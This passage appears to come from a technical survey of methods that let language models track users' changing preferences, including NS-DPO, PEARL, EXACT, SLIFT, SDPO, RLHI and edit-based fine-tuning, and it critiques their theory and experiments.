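$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big).$$

The developer wants the reward at the present time $T$, but the comparisons come from earlier times $t_i$. Son and colleagues fit the present reward to all of them and give the older ones less weight:

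$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i},T) - r(x_i,y_{l,i},T)\big).$$

Rewriting the present reward in terms of the policy, as in ordinary DPO, gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right).$$

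A comparison from the latest period has weight 1, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the loss becomes that of DPO.

The discount partly offsets DPO's tendency to make its largest updates on outdated pairs. Once the policy has learned a 2-point preference for brevity, an old pair in which detail won gets 7.4 times as much weight, without the discount, as a new pair in which brevity won. With $\gamma = 0.937$, the old pair gets less weight only if it is at least 31 rounds older than the new one.

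### Learning error and tracking error

Each past choice can differ from what the present preference predicts for two reasons. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the user chose the detailed answer and 0 otherwise, and let $P_t$ be the probability of that choice at time $t$. Then

$$o_i - P_T = \underbrace{(o_i - P_{t_i})}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(P_{t_i} - P_T)}_{\text{drift}}.$$

Suppose the user chose detail in round 50 and the system is now at round 60. The total discrepancy is 0.88, of which 0.12 is noise and 0.76 is drift. Noise averages out over many comparisons, and whatever remains is the learning error. Drift produces the tracking error. The drift is 0.76 for every comparison from before the change, so collecting more old comparisons doesn't reduce the tracking error. Only giving them less weight does, but that leaves fewer comparisons to average out the noise.

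Son and colleagues bound the two errors separately and combine them. They prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the trained policy's expected reward at time $T$ falls short of the best policy's by at most order

$$d\, B^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ the number of features. This is the shortfall at a single time, whereas dynamic regret adds up the shortfalls over all rounds. The main assumptions are:

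- Policies are log-linear, which means that the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\phi(x,y)\cdot\theta}$ for known features $\phi$ and adjustable parameters $\theta$, both of limited size.
- The reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Every period supplies some comparisons, with a fixed minimum and maximum.
- The best $\theta$ moves a total distance of at most $B$, and the developer knows $B$.

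The bound uses the discount $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B/(dT)}$. Quadrupling the number of periods only doubles the half-life, so the effective amount of data grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas in the standard results for fixed preferences it takes four times as many.

The theorem is too strong for sudden changes, however. If preferences reverse just after the last recorded comparison, no method could learn the new preference, because nothing in the record reflects it. The assumptions allow such a reversal as long as the jump is no larger than $B$, yet the bound still falls to zero as $n$ grows. One step of the proof averages over time, which works when the movement is spread evenly but fails for a late jump. The rate is therefore believable only for gradual drift.

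### Choosing the discount

In the paper's synthetic test, there are 8 features and 100 time steps. The best $\theta$ stays put for 33 steps, turns through a quarter of a circle of radius 2 over the next 33, and then stays put again. It travels about 3.14 in total, so

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{3.14}{8 \times 100}} \approx 0.94,$$

and feedback loses half its weight in about 11 steps.

The formula depends on how far preferences move, but not on when they move. A sudden jump between the same two endpoints covers a distance of 2.83 and gives almost the same discount. If that jump came at step 91, more than half the weight at the end would still be on outdated comparisons.

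The formula is also of little use for a real language model. The last layer of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 features, and for the same movement the formula would give a half-life of about 250 steps, longer than the whole record. In their language model experiments, Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 or calculated it from the known date of the change.

### Tests on simulated drift

The synthetic data had 20 comparisons per step between 16 possible responses. Son and colleagues measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the trained policy ranks in line with present preferences. NS-DPO stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, and DPO did clearly worse. A sliding window of 33 steps reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO but needed more training steps, while longer windows included conflicting data and lost accuracy. The range of good settings was wide partly because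 preferences in this test had been stable for the last 34 steps, which gave the learner 680 up-to-date comparisons.

For language models, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three datasets with artificial drift:

| Source of prompts | Simulated change | Result for NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 10,000 training pairs | labels switch from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81 | above 50% throughout, and up to about 20 points ahead of methods that ignore time |
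| GlobalOpinionQA, 10,000 pairs | US survey opinions shift gradually to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | above 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignore time |
| Helpful-Harmless, 15,000 training pairs | labels shift from helpfulness to safety, suddenly or gradually | over 10 points ahead of DPO under gradual drift |

An accuracy just above 50% is barely better than guessing, but it means that the policy had stopped following the old preference, which DPO often failed to do. When the UltraFeedback labels switched at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflected the new reward model. A discount of 0.95 raises those comparisons' share of the weight to about 65%. NS-DPO's advantage depended on the size of the change, and it performed about as well as DPO when the two reward models disagreed on no more than 70% of the pairs. Adding each comparison's time step to the prompt did not help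 much.

Son and colleagues also tested NS-DPO on UltraFeedback without drift, as a control, and it matched DPO. They conclude that developers can use the discount even when they don't know whether preferences have changed. The control supports this for large datasets. A discount of 0.95 leaves the equivalent of about 39 equally weighted steps, or 3,900 comparisons at 100 per step. For a single user who makes one comparison per step, it leaves the equivalent of only 39 comparisons, and the lost data could matter much more.

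In the Helpful-Harmless tests with a sudden change, Son and colleagues set NS-DPO's $\gamma$ using the step at which the labels switch, $t_{\mathrm{cp}}$, which a deployed system would not know. They used $\gamma = 1 - \log(100)/(100 - t_{\mathrm{cp}})$. For a switch at step 81, this gives 0.76 and leaves the older comparisons with less than 1% of the weight.

All of this training was offline, on a fixed dataset, with labels from reward models or survey data rather than from people who had changed their minds. The scores also measure how the policy ranks existing answers, not how good its own answers are. Son and colleagues give the example of how well language models solve maths problems, a question that had a different answer in 2020 than in 2025.

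Nobody seems to have published a test of NS-DPO on a newer model, but researchers have tested later personalisation methods in similar simulations. In a test with 20 users, *SPRInG* (2026) trained on one author's data for two periods, switched to another author for two, and then returned to the first. Its scores for writing abstracts stayed close to those from a run without the switch. *COPE* (2026) stores each user's preferences in a learned vector. Its personalisation score fell slightly when a new person took over the vector, then recovered with further training. These swaps test how quickly a system can relearn, but they show little about whether it would overreact to a user who hasn't changed.

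### Has the preference changed?

A system should react faster to a surprising choice when preferences change more often. Suppose a user has so far preferred detailed answers, and the system starts with a 1% probability that she has switched to preferring short ones. With a 2-point preference either way, she is 7.4 times as likely to choose the short answer if she has switched. One such choice raises the probability of a switch to 7%, two raise it to 36%, and three to 80%. If the starting probability is 0.01%, the same three choices raise it only to 4%.

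*HyperTrace* (2026) does something similar with preferences described in ordinary language. It keeps several weighted hypotheses about what the user currently wants, such as concise implementation details or broader explanations. A language model scores the candidate answers under each hypothesis, and hypotheses that predict the user's choice gain weight. When several hypotheses become nearly identical, the system merges them and adds different ones, because a long stable period could otherwise leave it with no hypothesis that fits a new preference. *HyperTrace* also warns that greetings, typos and requests for clarification are not reliable evidence of preference.

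### Forgetting only what has gone wrong

A user who tires of long answers probably still wants accurate ones, but windows, restarts and discounts discard evidence about accuracy at the same rate as evidence about length. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting only along the dimensions where predictions have started to fail.

PEARL chooses among ready-made answers. A small neural network predicts the user's rating $\hat r_k$ of each candidate $k$, and a matrix records how much evidence the system has in each direction of a 128-dimensional feature space. From this matrix comes an uncertainty $\sigma_k$ for each candidate. PEARL also keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user:

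$$e_t = \alpha\, e_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,|r_t - \hat r_t|.$$

It then picks the candidate with the highest $\hat r_k + c\, e_t\, \sigma_k$, where $c$ is a constant. When predictions are good, $e_t$ is small and the system picks the answer with the best predicted rating, but when they are bad, it tries answers whose predicted ratings are less certain.

The selective forgetting happens in the matrix. Normally, each rating reduces uncertainty along the features of the answer shown, and nothing raises it again. In PEARL, if an error is larger than the user's running average error, the system adds uncertainty back in that direction only, in proportion to the squared error and never beyond the starting level. A surprise about length can therefore make the system less certain about the user's length preference without affecting its certainty about formality. To achieve the same effect, uniform discounting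 must add uncertainty in every direction. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if 5 of 128 dimensions change, uniform discounting adds about 25 times as much uncertainty in total, assuming the system is about equally certain in all directions.

The smoothing factor $\alpha$ determines how fast the tracker responds. If a change raises every later error to at least $\delta$, then $e_t$ reaches at least $\delta(1-\alpha^k)$ after $k$ interactions. It passes half of $\delta$ within 7 interactions when $\alpha = 0.9$, and after one when $\alpha = 0.3$, the value used in the tests. The PEARL paper calls this a detection delay of one interaction. But the tracker reacts just as quickly to one odd rating from a stable user, which lifts a tracker near zero to 70% of the error when $\alpha = 0.3$, compared with 10% when $\alpha = 0.9$. The tracker therefore measures recent error, not whether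 the user has changed. False alarms do little harm in PEARL because they only cause some extra exploration, and in the tests it added uncertainty after about 40% of interactions.

### How strong is the regret argument for PEARL?

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy first show that a system that never updates loses reward in proportion to time. If a fraction $f$ of users reverse their preferences and the system loses an average reward of $\bar\Delta$ in each interaction with these users, its expected loss over $m$ rounds is at least $f m \bar\Delta$. This result is sound, but it only rules out never updating.

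The paper next argues that no fixed amount of exploration works well for both stable and changing users, since constant exploration wastes rounds on stable users and too little delays recovery for changing ones. The intuition is reasonable, but the proof has a gap because it treats an upper limit on the loss from exploration as a lower limit. If all candidates are equally uncertain, for instance, the exploration bonus doesn't change which one the system picks and so causes no loss.

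Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's main bound on PEARL's lost reward has three parts. Stable users contribute an amount proportional to the remaining prediction error, changed users contribute roughly $\sqrt{d\,T_u}$ each over $T_u$ interactions, and the delay in the tracker adds a little more. The loss from exploration thus depends mainly on how many users changed rather than on the total number of users. However, the bound is far too large to guarantee anything in practice. For 750 changed users with about 33 interactions each, they put the second part at about 161,000. The whole run has about 50,000 interactions with rewards between 0 and 1, so no system could lose more than about 50,000.

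### PEARL's results

The tests used answers from language models but did not retrain those models or generate new text. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy took the answers from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 interactions that had four candidate answers with clearly different ratings, and trained the rating predictor on half of each user's data. To simulate drift, they inverted all later ratings for some users, so the best answer became the worst.

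When half the users' preferences were inverted, PEARL's average rating was 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. A greedy system with the same updates but no exploration scored 0.601, the best sliding window 0.560, and random choice 0.542. A version with restarts came within 0.02 of PEARL, and one with a discount of 0.99 scored 0.06 lower than PEARL. Without drift, PEARL and the greedy system scored about the same, at 0.681 and 0.684.

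These scores come after ten passes through the same interactions, whereas a deployed system processes each conversation once. After one pass, PEARL was 1.3 points worse than the greedy system when a quarter of the users had changed, had no significant advantage when half had, and was 4.7 points better when three quarters had. The evidence for a benefit is therefore weak under the moderate drift that a real service would more plausibly face.

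The simulation also doesn't match the case PEARL was designed for. Inverting a user's ratings reverses all her preferences at once, so someone who liked accurate answers now likes inaccurate ones. A better test would change one preference and leave the others alone. PEARL also forgets selectively only when it computes its confidence. Its predictor still forgets by date, because it trains on at most the 2,000 most recent observations.

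### Preferences that depend on the topic

The learner should not forget earlier feedback after every reversal, because the earlier and later choices can both be valid at the same time. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) describes a PRISM participant who preferred a neutral summary of a post about wedding invitations but a fuller narrative for one about an insurance claim. Discounting older feedback would treat the later choice as a better guide to the next request, whatever its topic.

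EXACT stores them separately. It starts from a fixed list of attributes, such as concise, formal or empathetic. For each past comparison, it looks for a small set $A$ of attributes that best explains the user's choice:

$$\max_{A}\; \log \pi(y_w \mid x, A) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x, A).$$

EXACT looks for attributes that, when added to the prompt, make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Trying every combination would take too long, so it adds the most helpful attribute one at a time. It saves the chosen attributes with the original prompt. For a new request, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and adds that prompt's attributes to the request. The model's weights stay the same, and the extra steps took about 5% of the response time in the experiments.

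Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for keeping feedback on different topics separate. If a user wants opposite things for two topics, an average over both is wrong for each, and more data doesn't correct the error. Looking up similar prompts avoids it if the topics are different enough and the system has enough examples of each.

However, the lookup does not use dates. In the running example, the user's questions stay much the same after she changes her mind. At request 60, 50 of the 59 stored prompts come from before the change. If the closest match is equally likely to be any of them, EXACT retrieves an outdated preference about 85% of the time. When building its initial index, EXACT also resolves duplicate prompts by keeping the attributes that fit a choice best, not the most recent ones. A system could weight past feedback by both similarity and age, but it would then need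 enough feedback on each topic to detect a change there, which a single user may not provide.

### How far should one piece of feedback reach?

A single message can also contain several kinds of feedback. A user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from cooking and request an unrelated poem. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, break such messages into parts and limit the effect of each. Their method, SLIFT, compares every part with the set of answers that would fully satisfy the original request:

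- If every fully satisfactory answer must meet the demand, it is a Fix, such as the factual correction.
- If only some of them meet it, it is a Spec, such as the cooking analogy.
- If it conflicts with the request, is unclear or concerns something else, it is a Null, such as the poem.

SLIFT then trains two adapters, small sets of added weights, on top of a frozen language model. One learns from the Fix parts and changes the model's default behaviour. The other learns from the Spec parts. It takes the request and the default answer, and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement for the model to carry out. Neither adapter is updated on Null parts. Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks of learning from user feedback, MemoryBench and WildFB.

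Under this scheme, "too long, give me two sentences" is a Fix if the user had already asked for a brief answer. If she hadn't mentioned length, it is a Spec, and the system should shorten only answers to suitable requests. That would prevent one complaint from making every answer terse. But the second adapter decides from the request and the answer, with no separate record of who is asking. Unless the conversation shows the user's tastes, the adapter can learn which tasks call for short answers but not which people want them.

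SLIFT's treatment of conflicts is a drawback when preferences change. If a user asks for a detailed explanation, sees it and replies that she would rather have two sentences, SLIFT's rules class her reply as a Null because it contradicts her original request. The clearest sign that she has changed her mind therefore has no effect on later answers.

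## How can ordinary conversations update the model's weights?

Users rarely rate an answer, but their next message often shows what was wrong with it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user repeated a request with a correction, a clarification or some other hint about what was missing. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction, partly because satisfied users often leave without replying. The 26.5% is probably too high. One user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then how its social classes saw the custom. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback, although the user may simply have wanted to know more.

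RLHF and DPO learn from scores or comparisons, so they cannot directly use feedback such as "Too long, give me two sentences." A system can use this feedback to re-examine the original answer or write a better one. If the user edits the answer herself, the system can learn from her version.

### Scoring an answer with the complaint in view

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, relies on the fact that language models can usually correct an answer once they have the complaint in their prompt. Distillation normally means training one model to imitate a stronger one. In SDPO the stronger model is the same model with one more piece of information, the user's next message. Each round has four steps:

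1. The model gives an answer $y$ to the conversation so far, $x$.
2. The user replies with a message $o$.
3. The system adds $o$ to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. It doesn't generate a new answer. It computes how likely each token of the old answer would have been with $o$ in view.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens that $o$ made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely.

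The size of the correction for token $y_i$ depends on its advantage,

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains that she said YES or NO only. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "YES" the model normally adds a comma with probability 0.60 and stops with probability 0.40, but that adding the complaint to the prompt lowers the comma's probability to 0.05. The comma's advantage is $\log(0.05/0.60) \approx -2.5$, so training makes it less likely and stopping more likely. If the complaint also raises the probability of "YES" from 0.70 to 0.75, its advantage is about $+0.07$, so training makes it slightly more likely. A thumbs-down would have penalised the whole answer,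 including the correct part.

On average, this update is the same as minimising a KL divergence between the current policy and its hindsight version, which stays fixed during the update:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big).$$

In the example, it shifts the 60:40 split between comma and stop towards 5:95. The equivalence holds for on-policy data, where the current model wrote the answer.

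Many messages are unrelated to the previous answer, and these have little effect in SDPO. When a user asked for a draft email and then for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. When the next message instead asked for a more formal tone, words such as "Quick" and "Hey" got large negative advantages. Some changes of topic produced small positive advantages, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on could slightly reinforce it.

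### Does SDPO maximise the user's reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that it does, under assumptions they call idealised:

- The user chooses her reply with probability proportional to $p(o \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$. The first factor is how common the reply is in general, and the second reflects how rewarding it is after this particular answer.
- The reward $r(x,y)$ of an answer is the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the replies it prompts.
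- Adding the reply to the prompt changes the model's probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule would, so that $\pi(y \mid x,o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,p(o \mid x,y)$.

For a whole answer, the average advantage is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x,o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y), \qquad Z(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y,o)}\big].$$

SDPO has been interpreted as implicitly maximising the user's hidden reward. However, $Z$ depends on the answer here, whereas in DPO $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer and cancels. An answer with a higher average advantage therefore need not have a higher reward. The average advantage is the KL divergence between the replies that this answer gets and the replies that users send in general, so it measures how distinctive the reaction is. Suppose a short answer gets thanks 90% of the time and a complaint 10%, a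 long answer does the reverse, and the model gives each half the time. Both then have an average advantage of about 0.37, so the objective does not favour the short one.

The Bayesian assumption also predicts the opposite of what happens in the paper's example. People say "I said YES or NO only" after wordy answers, so by Bayes' rule the complaint is evidence that the answer was wordy and should make the comma more likely. In practice the comma becomes less likely because the model is prompted to treat the complaint as guidance. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why SDPO works, and the support for the method comes from its experiments.

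### Training on 14,000 real conversations

The first experiments used WildFeedback, a part of WildChat that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. About 14,000 of its conversations include at least one follow-up, which gave some 50,000 sets of context, answer and reply. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models in training, so the update was only an approximation of on-policy SDPO. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models and tested them before and after:

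| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | IFEval (explicit instructions) | Arena-Hard v2 (maths and coding) | Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
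| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The 4-billion-parameter model had both the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, and the clearest loss, 1.2 points on maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the signal is weaker or less stable in models that interpret follow-ups less reliably. Most other changes were small.

Ordinary supervised training on the logged answers cut the 4B model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO's gains didn't come from imitating GPT. When the researchers replaced WildFeedback with an equally large random sample of WildChat, the 8B model still improved slightly on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but lost 0.6 points on maths and coding. Unfiltered follow-ups therefore contain a usable but weak signal. These tests measure general quality across many users, so they don't show whether a model can adapt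 to one person's preferences.

### Following one simulated user

Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test SDPO. Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B played the user and also compared the trained model's answers with the original's on 256 other prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. It preferred the trained model in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. With a batch size of 16, 50 interactions is only about three updates. The trained model matched, and sometimes beat, the original model when the original had the full user profile in its prompt.

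In the reversal experiment, the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. SDPO quickly reversed what it had learned and converged to the new preference. This fits the method's design, since each update uses only the latest batch. Unlike a DPO model trained on the whole history, SDPO has no stored record of old choices to outweigh the new ones. The drawback is that there is also no long, stable record against which to check a strange batch.

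The algorithm as written updates the weights after every reply, but the experiments updated them in batches, which would delay adaptation to a single user. In the running example, a batch of 16 would cover requests 49 to 64. Even if the user complained from request 51 on, the weights would not change until she had made 14 requests under her new preference. Within a conversation, the model could still use her complaint from the context.

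The third experiment tested whether new preferences erase old ones. Over 1,500 interactions, Qwen3-8B met three dislikes in turn, for 500 interactions each:

- emojis and icons
- filler praise at the start of an answer and stock offers of help at the end
- long lists and heavy formatting

Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and the judge, because smaller models were too unreliable for these profiles. For each preference, the researchers compared the current model with the version from just before that preference appeared. Gains on earlier preferences remained strong as the model learned later ones. However, all three preferences favour plainer text, so training on one probably helps with the others. Preferences that partly conflict, such as brevity and thorough caveats, would be a harder test of whether the model forgets.

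The simulated users were also unusually helpful. They had instructions to comment only on the preferences in their profile, briefly and in plain language, so nearly every reply was relevant feedback. The judge was told to ignore factual correctness, and in all three experiments it was the same model as the user. The speed of adaptation in these tests is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate for real people. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that SDPO does not distinguish a sincere user from one who is steering the model towards unsafe behaviour.

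*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), developed at about the same time, handles vague replies by extracting up to two signals from each reply. A separate model votes on whether the reply shows approval, disapproval or neither, which gives a score for almost every answer. If the reply also contains a correction, the separate model condenses it into a short hint, which replaces the raw message in a comparison like SDPO's. "Thanks, looks good" yields a score but no hint. Scoring and training run in the background, so users don't have to wait for them. In simulations with users from different professions, the system matched each user's preferences in about 10.3 sessions.

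Wang and colleagues also report that this kind of training becomes unstable when the hint changes the model's predictions too much. They therefore choose the hint that makes the model's predictions overlap most with its normal ones, and cap the size of each token's correction. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found that self-distillation from feedback alone gave only modest improvements for agents that act in software environments, and proposed also training the model to predict the feedback.

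### Rewriting answers and scoring them against a persona

Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), a method from Jin and colleagues at Meta, turns conversations into the pairs that DPO trains on. A language model first summarises each user's past messages into a persona of up to five points, such as a liking for statistics. RLHI then builds the pairs in one of two ways.

With user-guided rewrites, the model revises an answer in line with the user's follow-up, and training treats the rewrite as preferred to the original. User-based rewards don't require a follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them based on the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair. Both versions include the persona in the input to the DPO loss, so one shared model learns to answer differently for different personas. For example, a single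 default length would disappoint many people, because of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% leaned towards concise answers and 50% towards expansive ones.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildChat. To avoid training on GPT output, they kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama, so some complaints may refer to faults that the new answers don't have. They then tested the model on later conversations from 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 choose between its answers and ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training, 52.0% after training with rewrites (54.9% with the persona also in the prompt), and 51.3% after training with persona-based rewards.

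The users' feedback accounts for only about 6 of the 19.5 points gained from rewrites. In a control condition, the model regenerated its answers without seeing the follow-up, and training on those pairs already raised the win rate to 46.3%. Feedback helped more with personalisation, where it added 7.9 points when the persona was in the prompt. In a human study, ten participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

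RLHI depended far more on filtering than SDPO did. Training on rewrites improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with filtering, but only 2.5 without it. One of the filters removes any rewrite that the persona-based reward model scores below the original answer. This protects the model from harmful or careless feedback, but it could also block a change of preference. After 50 requests, the running user's persona would record that she likes detail. When she then asks for two sentences, the reward model may score the short rewrite below the long original, and the filter would discard it. The system can update a persona as messages arrive, but Jin and colleagues didn't test how quickly the persona would reflect a new preference. They trained on fixed data and left continuous updating to future work.

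### Learning from edits

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user's edit of a response from $y$ to $y'$ can serve as three kinds of training data. The model can imitate $y'$, learn through DPO that $y'$ is better than $y$, or be trained with reinforcement learning to minimise the amount of editing.

Their analysis shows when imitation falls short. Let $q(y' \mid x,y)$ be the probability that the user turns $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ the ideal policy. They assume that

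$$\frac{q(y' \mid x,y)}{q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)},$$

so edits tend to go from worse answers to better ones. They also assume that the user turns any draft into the best possible answer with probability at least $\gamma$. The distance between the edited drafts and the ideal policy is then at most $1-\gamma$ times the distance for the originals. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, the guarantee for imitation still leaves up to 80% of the original distance, however many edits the system collects. DPO's guarantee has no such floor, because under the first assumption the pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model. It does require data that cover the kinds of answers the policy might give.

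In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and Qwen3 32B edited them to fit hidden preferences that depended on the type of source text. The tasks come from the work on PRELUDE, which infers written memories from edits instead of training on them. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from a thorough editor, who enforced every preference, and as many again from a partial editor, who enforced only a few at a time. They then measured how much the thorough editor still had to change over 200 new rounds, relative to the length of the answer:

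| Method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

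As the theory predicts, imitation worked much less well on summaries with the partial editor. DPO was best for emails, but when it learned from the thorough editor, it made summaries worse than no training did. The worst-case gap to the best method was smallest for the bandit, at 0.159, and nearly as small for the combined loss, at 0.161. Misra and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on the edit cost because their version was too hard to implement.

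During the 200 rounds, the weights stayed fixed and only the bandit adapted. It favours the model with the lowest average edit cost so far and gives a bonus to models it has rarely tried. Because the average counts all rounds equally, the bandit would adapt slowly if the user's preferences changed. Misra and colleagues replaced the editor with Llama 3.3 70B at test time and the main results held, but the new editor enforced the same preferences as the old one.

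The paper also analyses a version that keeps training during use. The model learns to imitate the user's edits from one period, is deployed for the next, and repeats the process. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the user's way of editing stays fixed, and it makes each period longer than the last, by a factor of about 1.6 when $\gamma = 0.2$. Longer periods suit a stable user, because later updates need more data to achieve smaller improvements. But if a user changes her mind after several months, the next update could take a long time to arrive.

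### What each method needs from the user

| Method | Needed from the user | When the weights change | Test on a changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | a reply that bears on the answer | after batches of 16 or 32 interactions in the online tests | yes, with a simulated user |
| RLHI, rewrites | a follow-up with feedback, and past messages | in training on fixed data | no |
| RLHI, persona-based rewards | past messages only | in training on fixed requests | no |
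| Training on edits | a corrected answer | before deployment | no, only a different editor |

An edit takes the user the most effort but is the least likely to be misunderstood. Edits suit drafts of emails or code better than explanations, which few people would bother to rewrite. A reply takes less effort, but the model has to interpret it. The persona requires no extra effort from the user, but for the same reason it may be slow to reflect a change in the user's preferences.

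The methods also differ in whom an update affects. In SDPO's personalisation tests, a separate copy of the model was trained for each simulated user. A service that applied the same updates to weights shared by all its users would need something like SLIFT to limit how much one person's feedback affects the others. RLHI avoids part of this problem by tying preferences to the persona in the prompt.

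Unlike Cursor's work on its code editor, none of these experiments updated a model through live use by real people. SDPO's reversal experiment is the only one here that tests a changed preference, and its simulated user could complain as soon as an answer had the wrong style. A real user might instead skim the long answers from request 51 on and ask her next question without complaining. The advantages SDPO computes would then be close to zero, and the model would keep giving her detailed answers.

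## Can a system adapt without changing its weights?

Training a separate copy of the model for each user, as in SDPO's personalisation tests, would be expensive for a service with millions of users. Retraining a released model can also invalidate the results of its developer's safety tests. A system avoids both problems if it keeps the weights fixed and changes the text the model reads or how the model picks each token.

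### Notes inferred from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of this idea. Its framework, PRELUDE, assumes that the user's edits in each round reflect a hidden preference that can be described in words, such as "bullet points, brief". The system tries to infer this description and minimize the edit distance, which is the number of tokens the user inserts, deletes or replaces.

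Their algorithm, CIPHER, works with a frozen GPT-4:

1. For a new document, it finds the $k$ most similar earlier documents and retrieves the preference notes stored with them.
2. If $k$ is more than 1, the model merges these notes into one description.
3. The system adds the description to the prompt, and the model writes a draft.
4. If the user makes more than minimal edits, the model writes a new note that explains them. Otherwise the system keeps the description it has just used.
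5. The system stores the note together with a numerical representation of the document.

Step 4 treats lightly edited drafts separately because a model that has to explain why a draft wasn't edited will infer that the user has no preference, when she may have left the draft alone because it followed her preference.

GPT-4 also played the user, whose preferences depended on the type of source. This simulated user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a tweet style with emojis for paper abstracts, and CIPHER had no information about the source type. Over 200 summaries, the total edit distance was 48,269 tokens without learning and 32,974 with CIPHER. Over 200 emails, the best version of CIPHER reduced it from 31,103 to 8,391. An assistant that combined all past edits into one general description had an edit distance of 57,915 tokens on summaries, which was worse than learning nothing.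 That fits the argument for EXACT, which also keeps feedback on different topics separate.

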